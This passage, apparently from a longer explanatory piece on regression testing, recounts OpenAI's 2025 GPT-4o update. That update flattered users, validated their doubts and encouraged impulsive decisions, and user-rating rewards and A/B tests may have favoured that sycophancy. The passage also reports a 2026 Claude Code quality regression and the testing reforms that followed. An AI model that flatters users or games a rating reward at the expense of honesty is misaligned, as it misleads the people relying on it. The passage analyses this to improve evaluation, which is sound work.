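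This is easier with agents than with drugs, because developers can keep a copy of the first agent and run it on the same new levels as the latest one. They shouldn't rely on the first agent's old scores, which may come from easier levels or an older simulator. If a later correction greatly improved one control, the first agent becomes too weak a reference for that control. Testers can use the improved agent instead, after retesting it on fresh levels in case its best score was lucky.

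### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

Language-model developers face the same decision, often without a clear measure of the behaviour they want to protect. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update combined several intended improvements rather than correcting one fault, but OpenAI still had to decide whether it had damaged anything else.

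OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks on the update before its launch. The update did well on stored tests of mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions with real users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the good scores and the testers' unease. It launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

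The fault may have contributed to the good A/B result. OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, and this one added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also count these ratings, so a model that learned to please users at the expense of honesty could score better in both training and the test. Adding more users to the test would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

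Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. As with the robot that lost all its tested skills after two edits, only a test of the combined version could have shown the full effect. Anthropic reported a similar problem in April 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. An instruction to write less, combined with other changes to the agent's instructions, made the agent write worse code. The model's weights hadn't changed, and Anthropic's tests didn't initially reproduce the problems users reported.

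According to InfoQ (2026), those tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to the instructions, along with gradual releases and waiting periods. Breadth matters most here, but the number of runs also matters. Ruling out a loss of 3 points requires about 1,400 pairs of runs if 20% of outcomes change, by the earlier formula for non-inferiority tests.

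OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a release. Previously, its blocking tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it had used tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. It also committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good. For a game agent, an equivalent rule would let an unexplained concern from an experienced tester stop the process until someone has turned it into a test and run it on both agents.
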